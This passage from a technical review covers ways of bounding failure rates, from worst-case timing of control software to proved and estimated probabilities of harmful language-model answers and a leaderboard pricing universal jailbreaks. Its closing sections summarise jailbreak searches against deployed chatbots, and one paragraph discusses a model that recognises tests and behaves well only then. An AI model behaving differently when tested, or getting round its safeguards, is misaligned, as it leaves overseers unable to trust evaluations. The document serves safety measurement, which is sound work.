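The bands also leave out confidence. Bishop and colleagues note that IEC 61508 requires more extensive evidence for higher levels but gives no guidance on how much evidence justifies a given degree of confidence. Two SIL 3 systems may therefore have very different chances of failing to meet SIL 3. By the worst-case formula, an assessor who is 99% sure that a system meets the SIL 3 limit of one in 1,000 must still assume a failure probability of about one in 91, which is within SIL 1.

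Aviation sets bands of permitted failure rates according to how much harm a failure would cause. In the US guidance that Zamalloa-Chion tabulates, failures with major effects may occur between once in 100,000 and once in 10 million flight hours, and catastrophic failures less than once in a billion. A developer can therefore satisfy the guidance by reducing a failure's harm instead of its frequency.

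### The longest run of a control program

Engineers can't prove a useful limit on the overall failure rate of complex software, but they can prove limits on some properties that safety depends on, such as the worst-case running time of a control program. Flight-control software repeats its calculations many times a second, and a correct command that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. As with privacy loss, a lower value is safer. The longest measured run gives the lower bound on the worst case, and static analysis gives the upper bound.

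The analyser divides the program into short stretches without branches. For each stretch, it calculates the longest time the processor could take, allowing for every state that earlier instructions might have left the processor in, such as whether a value is already in fast memory or has to come from slow memory. The analyser then finds the slowest route through the whole program, using a maximum number of repetitions for each loop.

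A hypothetical program reads eight sensors. It takes 40 microseconds to start, 20 for each normal reading and 50 for each faulty one. In tests, at most three sensors have been faulty at once. A separate device hands control to a backup computer as soon as a fifth sensor fails, so the program never has to process more than four faulty readings. The analyser examines only the program, so it has to allow for eight faulty readings.

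| | Faulty readings | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run measured | 3 | 290 microseconds |
| True worst case | 4 | 320 microseconds |
| Limit proved by static analysis | 8 | 440 microseconds |

The interval runs from 290 to 440 microseconds, so the proved limit is 52% above the longest measured run. This gap has no standard width, but it is roughly tens of percent for well-structured code on a predictable processor. It can be much larger on chips where several cores compete for the same memory, because the analyser has to assume that the cores delay each other whenever they can.

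A designer who needs a guarantee must reserve as much time as the proved limit. If the deadline is 400 microseconds, this program will always meet it, but the designer can't yet prove that. The designer could use a faster processor or tell the analyser that at most four readings can be faulty. The second option lowers the proved limit to 320 microseconds but makes the proof depend on the device that hands over control.

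Some developers instead add a margin to the longest measured run. A margin of 20% gives 348 microseconds here, which happens to be enough. If the device reacted one fault later, the program could take 350 microseconds, and the tests would not show that the margin was too small.

The choice of hardware largely determines whether a limit on running time can be proved. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, from an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Kästner (2015) accepted that some processors allow no guarantee of worst-case running time. Kästner, whose company AbsInt sells static analysers, concluded that designers should choose a predictable processor and prove the limit. He added that such proofs are possible even on complex single-core processors.

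In the same exchange, Broster defended a statistical alternative in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. His company, Rapita Systems, sells tools for checking the timing of software. He argued that it is acceptable for a program to have some probability of missing its deadline, as long as engineers can reliably calculate that probability and it is well below one in a billion per hour. Engineers would then avoid designing for a worst case that almost never happens. But nobody can observe enough runs to check such a small probability directly, so the figure depends on a model of how running times vary, and Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation applies to it.

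Kästner's approach also has a drawback, since a predictable processor may be slower on average than an unpredictable one. The designer trades some performance for a limit that an analyser can prove, much as the networks trained for verification lost ordinary accuracy. *Design for Validation* recommends planning for this from the start, so that a system's reliability doesn't directly depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

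## Language models: how often a harmful answer appears

Tests of language models, like tests of reactor software, often end without a failure. A model picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt safely 999 times and harmfully once. The probability of a harmful answer is the counterpart of a failure rate per demand. It has a definite value once the tester specifies the model and its settings, the rule for judging harm, and either one prompt or a distribution of prompts.

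A lower rate of harmful answers is safer, so the harmful answers found set the lower bound. If the tester only samples answers, the lower end of the confidence interval stays at zero until a harmful one appears. A tester with access to the model's internals can raise the lower bound before then, because the model calculates a probability for every word it might choose next.

### A small tree of answers

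*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy model that receives a request to list the files in a folder and answers with a computer command. The judge classifies an answer as harmful if it contains a command that deletes files or changes access rights, or if it names the password file.

The possible answers form a tree that branches at each word, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. For example, the model writes the listing command first with probability 0.60, adds the option for hidden files with probability 0.60, and stops there with probability 0.83. The probability of this answer is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.30.

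| Branch | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lists all files, including hidden ones, and stops | 0.30 | safe |
| Lists the ordinary files and stops | 0.18 | safe |
| Prints the location of the home folder and stops | 0.10 | safe |
| Starts with the delete command | 0.12 | harmful |
| Starts with the access-rights command | 0.05 | harmful |
| Everything else | 0.25 | unresolved |

The harmful branches add up to 0.17 and the safe branches to 0.58, so the model answers harmfully between 17% and 42% of the time, depending on how the unresolved branches turn out. The tester can count a harmful branch from its first word because, under this rule, nothing that follows makes the answer safe again. Resolving more branches would narrow the interval from both ends.

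### Lower bounds from harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues use the harmful branches to calculate a lower bound for real models. To look for these branches, their program first compares the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, which gives a direction associated with harm. It repeatedly extends the partial answer that best combines high probability with activity in that direction. When the judge flags a partial answer, the program adds its probability to the total. If the direction is a poor guide, the program finds less harm, but the lower bound is still correct.

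They ran seven experiments on three open models, with a budget of 1,000 tokens for each setting. That was enough to sample only about 11 to 95 complete answers. These are four of the results:

| Subject of the prompt | Model and temperature | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explosive | Phi-4, 1.0 | 0 to 26.4% | 1 in 44 trillion |
| An explosive | Llama 3.2 3B, 0.8 | 0 to 4.9% | 1 in 1.7 million |
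| Bank robbery | Llama 3.1 8B, 1.0 | 2.4% to 20.7% | 1 in 240 million |
| Breaking into Wi-Fi | Llama 3.1 8B, 1.0 | 2.7% to 23.5% | 1 in 1.8 quadrillion |

The search helped when sampling found nothing. In one experiment, it found a rare opening token that led the model to give harmful answers, which ordinary sampling would almost always miss. But a rate of 1 in 44 trillion has little practical meaning, and where harm was common enough to sample, sampling gave a lower bound millions of times higher than the search did. The sampling bound holds only at a stated confidence level, while the search bound has no sampling error. A tester can run both methods and report the higher bound, including the confidence level if it came from sampling.

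In six of the seven experiments, the judge was a list of words. It flagged answers that named a listed item even when they warned the user against breaking the law. The lower bounds are exact for the word list, which is only a rough measure of harm.

### Both bounds for one prompt

The program BEAVER also counts the safe branches, so it gives a full interval. It always examines the most probable unresolved branch next. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every branch above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

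The tests covered five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters and used 300 prompts per task. Each prompt included instructions meant to provoke harm. The table restates some of the average bounds as probabilities of a harmful answer.

| Task and model | Longest answer | Harmful answers | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing an email address, Qwen3-4B | 16 tokens | 48.3% to 48.7% | 16 |
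| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 32 tokens | 9.2% to 31.6% | 560 |
| Toxic text, Gemma-3-12B | 32 tokens | 68.3% to 96.9% | 595 |

These upper bounds are proved and far from vacuous, which partly answers the doubt that anything useful can be proved about large models. However, each proof covers a single prompt and a very short answer. Longer answers have many more branches, and narrow intervals require many model runs even at 32 tokens. On a task about insecure code, narrowing the average interval for Qwen3-4B from 39 points to 15 took 28 times as many runs.

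Wadhwa and colleagues also wrote their own version of the search by Nazeri and colleagues and gave it a similar budget. On 50 of the toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, this version found an average lower bound of 34%, compared with 70% for BEAVER.

The proofs assume the model's calculated probabilities are exact, but the software that runs the model returns slightly different values each time. Two identical runs of BEAVER gave different verdicts on three to six of the 300 prompts in a task. The sampling settings affect the results more. At a temperature of 0.7, with the model limited to its most likely words, the average interval for insecure code shrank from 25 points to about 1, but that narrower interval doesn't apply to the same model at a temperature of 1.

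### Estimates for rare answers

For longer answers, testers can estimate the probability instead of bounding it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much testers can miss by checking only one answer per request. They put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

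The faster method, importance sampling, draws answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. Using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, importance sampling produces estimates that match those from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The estimate can be too low if the altered model rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original does give, so it isn't a bound in either direction.

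The estimates also show that a bound for one prompt, however tight, cannot be applied to another, even a rewording of the same request. Angell and colleagues had a different model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the worst rewording.

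They therefore use the estimates to forecast the harm probability of the worst prompt in a larger set. If 0.1% of prompts have a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of 5,000 random prompts exceeds it is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3%. Forecasts from 30% of their reworded requests closely matched the results for the other 70%. Both groups came from a random split of the same requests, so the test doesn't show how well the forecasts work on prompts from another source.

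### Lumos and distributions of prompts

To make a claim about many prompts, a tester has to specify how the prompts are chosen. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for doing this. The tester draws up a graph with a piece of text at each node and links between related pieces. A short program picks nodes at random, with probabilities that the tester sets, and fits their text into a template. To produce a three-turn conversation, for example, it can pick a question and then move twice to a linked question that it hasn't used yet. Each run starts from the same state, so the prompts are independent draws from one distribution.

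The same approach works for images. Chaudhary and colleagues generated simulated road scenes and asked Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. The 95% confidence intervals for the model's accuracy were 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

For privacy, they took ten prompts that ask for a real person's email address and combined each with 50 random mixtures of instructions meant to stop the model refusing. They ran BEAVER on every combination, averaged its bounds and added a margin for sampling error. These are some of the results, restated as the probability that the model reveals private data:

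| Prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 40.0% | 0 to 20.9% |
| Fourth | 5.3% to 96.3% | 0 to 45.7% |
| Fifth | 44.1% to 100% | 79.1% to 100% |
| Average of all ten | 10.4% to 61.2% | 23.7% to 47.6% |

BEAVER proves its bounds for each prompt it examines, but extending them from 50 prompts to the whole distribution is a statistical inference that holds only with 95% confidence.

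That step accounts for much of the width. If BEAVER returns the same value for all 50 prompts, the margin is still

7 × ln(80) / (3 × 49) = 0.209,

which explains why several of Qwen's intervals are exactly 20.9 points wide. With 500 prompts, this margin would fall to about 2 points. In Llama's interval for the fourth prompt, the margins at the two ends contribute at least 42 of the 91 points.

The rest of the width comes from unresolved branches. Without the added instructions, all ten of Llama's intervals started at zero, and one ran from 0 to 100%. This is probably because a model can refuse in many different ways, each too improbable for BEAVER to examine. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this with refusals in their own tests. A model that nearly always refuses can therefore have a very wide interval.

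Chaudhary and colleagues also sampled one answer per prompt at the models' default settings and got an interval of 1% to 6% for both models. They attribute the difference from BEAVER's results to those settings, because BEAVER covers everything the model could generate.

### What a clean benchmark shows

Most published test results involve neither trees nor random programs. They come from a fixed list of prompts, and Kaur calculates how far a clean result on such a list should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be p or half of p. A run of n clean prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

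[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

| Higher rate | Clean prompts | Chance of the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 520 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 520 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 520 | 49.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 38% |

The same run with no failures is strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. A 1% failure rate predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, so even a single failure would favour a lower rate.

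Under the zero-failure bound, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 clean prompts, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A clean run of 100,000 isn't enough, because a model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass that test 37% of the time.

Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven had the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% harm rate, but none had the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. The suites had only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 0.5% harm rate and one with a 1% rate. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. The audit used only the size of each suite and assumed the harm rates, so it doesn't measure the quality of the prompts. One suite tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice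 quiz.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report this rate. Even when a failed campaign greatly changes a reader's estimate, the interval claim stays the same.

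### A thousand answers from five prompts

All of these sample sizes assume independent trials. Repeated answers to one prompt are independent if the model starts afresh each time, but they give information only about that prompt. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the others. A tester who asks five random prompts 200 times each has a 95% chance (0.99^5) of seeing no failures in the 1,000 answers. With 1,000 different random prompts, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

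Benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes because their writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, that raises the upper limit after a clean run from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur recommends a statistical model of the clustering for an exact figure.

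Reports seldom give enough detail for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and for one of those four prompts, about half of the answers were bad. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful answer is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of answers that were harmful matters more to users, but readers can't work it out from the card.

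### From the test to deployment

Even a large test with independent prompts bounds the harm rate only for the distribution it samples. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so they don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. Nobody knows whether they represent real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

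Without an assumption that links the two distributions, a clean test sets no upper limit below 100% on harm in deployment. All the harmful answers could come from prompts that the test almost never includes and users often write. A partial link gives a partial limit. Suppose that 90% of real prompts follow the test distribution, where the upper limit is 0.57%, and nothing is known about the other 10%. The limit for deployment is then

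0.9 × 0.57% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.5%.

Nearly all of it comes from the prompts that the test didn't represent.

It is harder to infer how a model will behave in use from its test results if the model can recognise tests. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well from then on, thousands of harmless answers all depend on that one detection, so a larger test of the same kind adds almost no evidence. Running the test on a model known to be unsafe may not reveal the problem, because that model may not recognise tests.

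This problem doesn't affect BEAVER's bounds for a fixed prompt, because the same model with the same text and settings has the same probabilities in a test as in use, whether or not it treats the text as a test. The problem arises when real prompts lack the clue that the model relied on to recognize a test. Testers can reduce it by drawing prompts from real traffic, which leaves the model fewer clues. But past traffic doesn't include the prompt that an attacker will write next, and an upper limit that covers that prompt requires a proof about every prompt the attacker may use.

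## Language models: what can be proved

Researchers can prove the most about text models that choose between a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative". A proof about such a classifier doesn't need a definition of harm, and it can cover an enormous number of texts if the attacker may change each text only slightly.

### Synonym swaps in film reviews

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied small classifiers that label film reviews positive or negative. An attacker may replace any number of words, each with one of up to eight near-synonyms. A review with 100 replaceable words has up to 9^100 versions, or about 10^95.

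Some of the classifiers use Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that reads a text one word at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed number of values. After ordinary training, these classifiers label 86% to 91% of unaltered reviews correctly. Attacks reduce this to about 50%, and the verifier can't certify any reviews. Their robust accuracy is therefore between 0% and about 50%.

The verifier uses interval bound propagation, starting from ranges that cover every permitted synonym. At each word, Mamba updates each number in its memory:

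new value = decay × old value + new input.

The decay lies between 0 and 1. Since it is never negative, the largest old value leads to the largest new one, and the update itself adds almost nothing to the error, however long the text is. Almost all of the error comes from calculating the ranges of the decay and the input, which depend on the word in complicated ways.

As with the two-pixel image, the verifier overestimates because it treats related values separately. If changing a word raises the final score by 1,000 through one path in the network and lowers it by 998 through another, the true effect is 2, but the verifier allows for 1,998, which is 999 times the true effect. Xie and Alanwar measured this ratio for very small changes to every word. It ranged from 508 to 178,000 in Mamba and similar models after ordinary training, and from 1.65 to 2.01 after training for verification.

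The ratio also depends on the shape of the ranges. In a related design, each update rotates pairs of values. With square ranges, the ratio reached about 5 × 10^65, because a rotated square fits only inside a larger upright square and so the ranges grow at every word. With circular ranges, which don't grow when rotated, the ratio for the same networks was between 5,000 and 6,300.

Xie and Alanwar also let the attacker put a passage before the review and repeat it any number of times, with different synonyms in each copy. They trained minGRU, a simpler relative of Mamba, to withstand this attack, and limited its memory to about 512 words. It classified 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly, and the verifier certified 72.2% against any number of copies. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so the interval runs from 72.2% to at most 83.7% even without testing any attacks. The same training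 worked less well for Mamba, whose ordinary accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

These models are robust to long texts partly because they lose information about earlier input. After 4,096 neutral words, they retained no detectable trace of an earlier review. A chatbot that must follow a long conversation can't gain robustness this way. The certificates also cover only one repeated passage at a time. The verifier could not certify any cases in which the attacker could freely build the added text from just eight words.

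### Filters for harmful prompts

Developers also use classifiers to flag harmful prompts before a chatbot answers, so a proof about a classifier could support a claim about a chatbot's safeguards. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) gives a condition under which such proofs work for long prompts. Suppose a classifier's memory is a single number, and each word multiplies the existing uncertainty by A and adds one unit. If A is 0.9, the uncertainty never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. If A is 1.1, it reaches about 138,000 units after 100 words, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

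Thapliyal trained a simple linear classifier on toxic comments, with a penalty that pushed the equivalent of A below 1. The share of correctly classified comments that the verifier could certify rose from 41% to 59%.

The theorem doesn't cover Thapliyal's more complex filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. That filter caught 99.4% of the AdvBench prompts in a test, and a standard logistic regression did at least as well. The attacker in the proof also makes small changes to the numbers that represent each word, and these changes don't correspond directly to edits of the text.

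### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A proof can also cover a model's accuracy over all its possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. Gross and colleagues wanted to know how much an explanation of how the network works could shorten a proof.

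The network gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one. The network then copies the number with the most weight, which is the largest.

The first shortcut was to prove that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original input. Shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations based on the explanation, then allow for the worst error each approximation could cause.

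| Proof | Computer operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation to group cases | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining errors | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and lowers the bound by less than five points. The third cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points. For proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely.

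The main obstacle was the part of each network that the explanation left out. This part looks like noise and has little effect in practice, but the proof has to cover the case where all the small errors combine in the worst way. When Gross and colleagues approximated three parts of the network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became vacuous.

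*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that learn an algebraic task and obtained bounds for a large fraction of them. Many of the others did not work as the explanation described, so a failed proof can reveal a wrong explanation.

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one type of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method and tries it on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. A second network, called a crosscoder, describes the activity in every layer as a combination of features. The proof then limits how far this description can drift from the real activity:

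new error limit = K × old error limit + error added by this layer.

K is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If K is 3 for every layer and each layer adds 0.1, the limit is 4 after four layers and about 27,000 after twelve.

The bound for the whole story model is vacuous, although bounds for some single layers are not. Part of the added error arises when several features affect the same neuron. A training penalty can concentrate each neuron's input on one feature. With this penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, up from 10% without it. The penalty reduces one source of error, but no one has yet used it to prove a useful bound for the whole model.

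### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, expects proofs will never work for large networks. Its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must rule out every unlikely way a network's parts could interact, and that proving a lack of structure is very hard. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because the digits show no pattern, but nobody has proved it.

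ARC therefore assumes that parts of a network are unrelated until someone finds a connection, then revises its estimate. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, this method gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's aim as estimating, without having to observe a failure, how often a model would fail catastrophically, and then training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Sampling could give a misleading estimate for a model that behaves well in every test, so ARC doesn't allow its methods to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones.

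The post illustrates the difference with the share of numbers below 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 530 qualify. A sampler would estimate 53%. ARC's method would count the 530 and assume that half of the unchecked numbers qualify, which gives 50.000003%. This estimate is very accurate if the unchecked numbers are evenly split, but could be far off otherwise.

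*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simple networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts from the known input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations and departures from a bell-shaped curve. The paper proves that for networks of width n and fixed depth, the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach a given small error. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

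The theorem limits the average error over many random networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any single one. Trained networks are also far from random. ARC would have to identify the structure that training adds and include it in the estimate, and its post says that researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this. A successful estimate could help someone judge where in a wide interval the true value lies, but it wouldn't narrow the interval.

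### Guaranteed Safe AI

Everything so far concerns what a network outputs, but a more ambitious programme aims to prove that those outputs won't cause harm in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing can't provide this assurance. They note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing.

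Their alternative has three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For an AI that controls a boiler, the specification might require the water to stay below 50°C. The world model would include the maximum rate at which the burner can heat the water, and the verifier would use that rate to check that the AI's commands keep the water below 50°C.

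The definition allows several kinds of guarantee, including a proof that a violation never happens, a proved upper limit on its probability, and an estimate that would approach such a limit with unlimited computing. Only the first two give a proved bound, since the estimate may still be too low when the computation stops.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit of the second kind. Its guardrail checks each action before the AI takes it. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as observations arrive. Each theory predicts how likely an action is to cause harm, and the guardrail rejects the action if a credible theory predicts too high a probability of harm.

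Suppose that there are ten theories, each with a prior probability of 10%, and that the observations rule out seven of them. These are the other three:

| Theory | Probability after the observations | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 30% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 0.57%. But if C is true, the chance of harm is 30%, so the average isn't an upper limit.

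The theorem shows which theories the guardrail can safely leave out. If a theory is true, the reciprocal of its probability doesn't rise on average as observations arrive. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So with 95% confidence, the true theory's probability never falls below a twentieth of its prior, or 0.5% here. Theory C is still above 0.5%, so the guardrail must use a 30% chance of harm. This guarantee covers all actions and all times at once, even if the AI's own actions affect what it observes.

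A simpler version multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted chance of harm, takes the largest product, and divides it by the 0.5% cutoff. Theory C has the largest product, 0.3%, which gives a limit of 60%. At 99% confidence, the cutoff falls to 0.1% and the limit becomes 300%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the first version still gives 30%.

Several conditions must hold before the theorem applies to a real system:

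- The list of theories must include the true one. The designer must also know a minimum for its prior probability, because the cutoff depends on it. With a million equally likely theories, the cutoff for 95% confidence is 5 in 100 million, so the guardrail has to consider very improbable theories.
- Each theory must assign a probability to harm, which requires a definition of harm.
- The guardrail must calculate the probabilities and find the most pessimistic credible theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues expect to use neural networks to approximate this, but the theorem doesn't cover errors in the approximation, and an AI might learn to exploit them.

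The guardrail was tested in a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward rules, where too large a reward causes an explosion. Guaranteeing 95% confidence would require a cutoff below 0.00005. At very low cutoffs, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the AI earned little reward. The guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion when the cutoff was high.

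In his blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computing power would improve the approximations and so make the guardrail safer. However, more computing power wouldn't add a theory that is missing from the list.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that nobody can independently check whether the true theory is on the list. Checking this would require confirming that the AI's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. Bengio and colleagues note that even if the true theory is missing, the probabilities concentrate on the theories closest to the truth when the observations are independent and come from a fixed source. That isn't enough to make the harm bound hold, because a theory can predict everyday events well and still be wrong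 about a rare disaster.

Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection to the whole programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that the proofs apply only to simplified representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the internal design of its software but not the physical landing.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees apply to a model of the world, but replies that the model doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can include the assumption that a temperature will stay below 50°C without predicting the temperature, and a proof based on that assumption is sound as long as the assumption is true. The system can also monitor itself and switch to a simpler backup controller if observations depart from the model. Guarantees can cover short periods, with a new proof required for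 each. The post adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that Guaranteed Safe AI makes them explicit.

The reply is convincing for a boiler, where engineers can measure how fast the water heats and add a margin. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because nobody has a model that reliably bounds what people will do with the chatbot's answers. Monitoring also detects an error only after events have departed from the model, which may be too late if one action can cause serious harm.

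### The best available bounds

The table lists properties from narrow to broad. Its first row comes from BEAVER, the program that bounds the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt.

| Property | System | Proved result | Main assumptions | Vacuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answer to one prompt | Qwen3-4B, 4 billion parameters | Probability of 9.2% to 31.6%, on average | Answers of up to 32 tokens; fixed settings | No |
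| Correct label despite synonym swaps | Two-layer Mamba, ordinary training | At least 0% of reviews | Listed synonyms only | Yes |
| The same, with a repeated passage added | Two-layer minGRU, trained for verification | At least 72.2% of reviews | Listed synonyms; one passage at a time; exact arithmetic | No |
| Correct label despite small shifts in word representations | Linear toxic-comment classifier | 59% of correctly classified comments | Shifts within a set limit | No |
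| Accuracy over all inputs | One-layer transformer that finds the largest of four numbers | At least 95.31%, or 70.2% with a shorter proof | All inputs equally likely | No |
| Performance of a whole language model | Story model, 33 million parameters | No useful limit | A crosscoder describes every layer | Yes |
| Harm from an AI's actions | Game with 1,024 theories | No more than the most pessimistic credible theory predicts | True theory on the list, with a known minimum prior; exact calculation | Sometimes |

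## Deployed chatbots: the cost of defeating safeguards

Nobody has proved a useful limit on what a deployed chatbot will do for an attacker who can write any prompt. Developers instead rely on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its answers, and testers measure how much effort it takes to get past them. As with a cipher's security level in bits, a higher figure is safer, and the best known attack sets an upper bound on it.

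### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by the cost of defeating their safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The tests used the developers' own online services, so they covered any filters around each model as well as the model's training.

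The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got specific, relevant and usable answers to at least 75% of the requests in a domain. The judges didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

Timm and colleagues combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. They first tested each candidate on eight requests per domain, then on 24 more if it worked on at least half. If it also worked on half of the 24, they tested it on all 72.

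| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 (estimate) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 (estimate) |

The average is the amount spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so the whole random search of Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700. This covers model usage fees but not the researchers' time or the cost of building their toolkit.

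FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. But neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok's biology safeguards. This is only weak evidence that those safeguards are strong, because the automated judges missed 33% of the successful biology answers that human reviewers found. If the judges missed a third of the answers from a jailbreak that worked on every biology request, it would score 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judges may miss fewer answers from the strongest jailbreaks, and they missed only 11% in the cyber domain.

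### How the attacker's method changes the price

Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak, adjusting for candidates that are nearly the same. They consider a careful attacker, who screens each candidate on eight requests, and a wasteful one, who runs the full 103-request test on every candidate.

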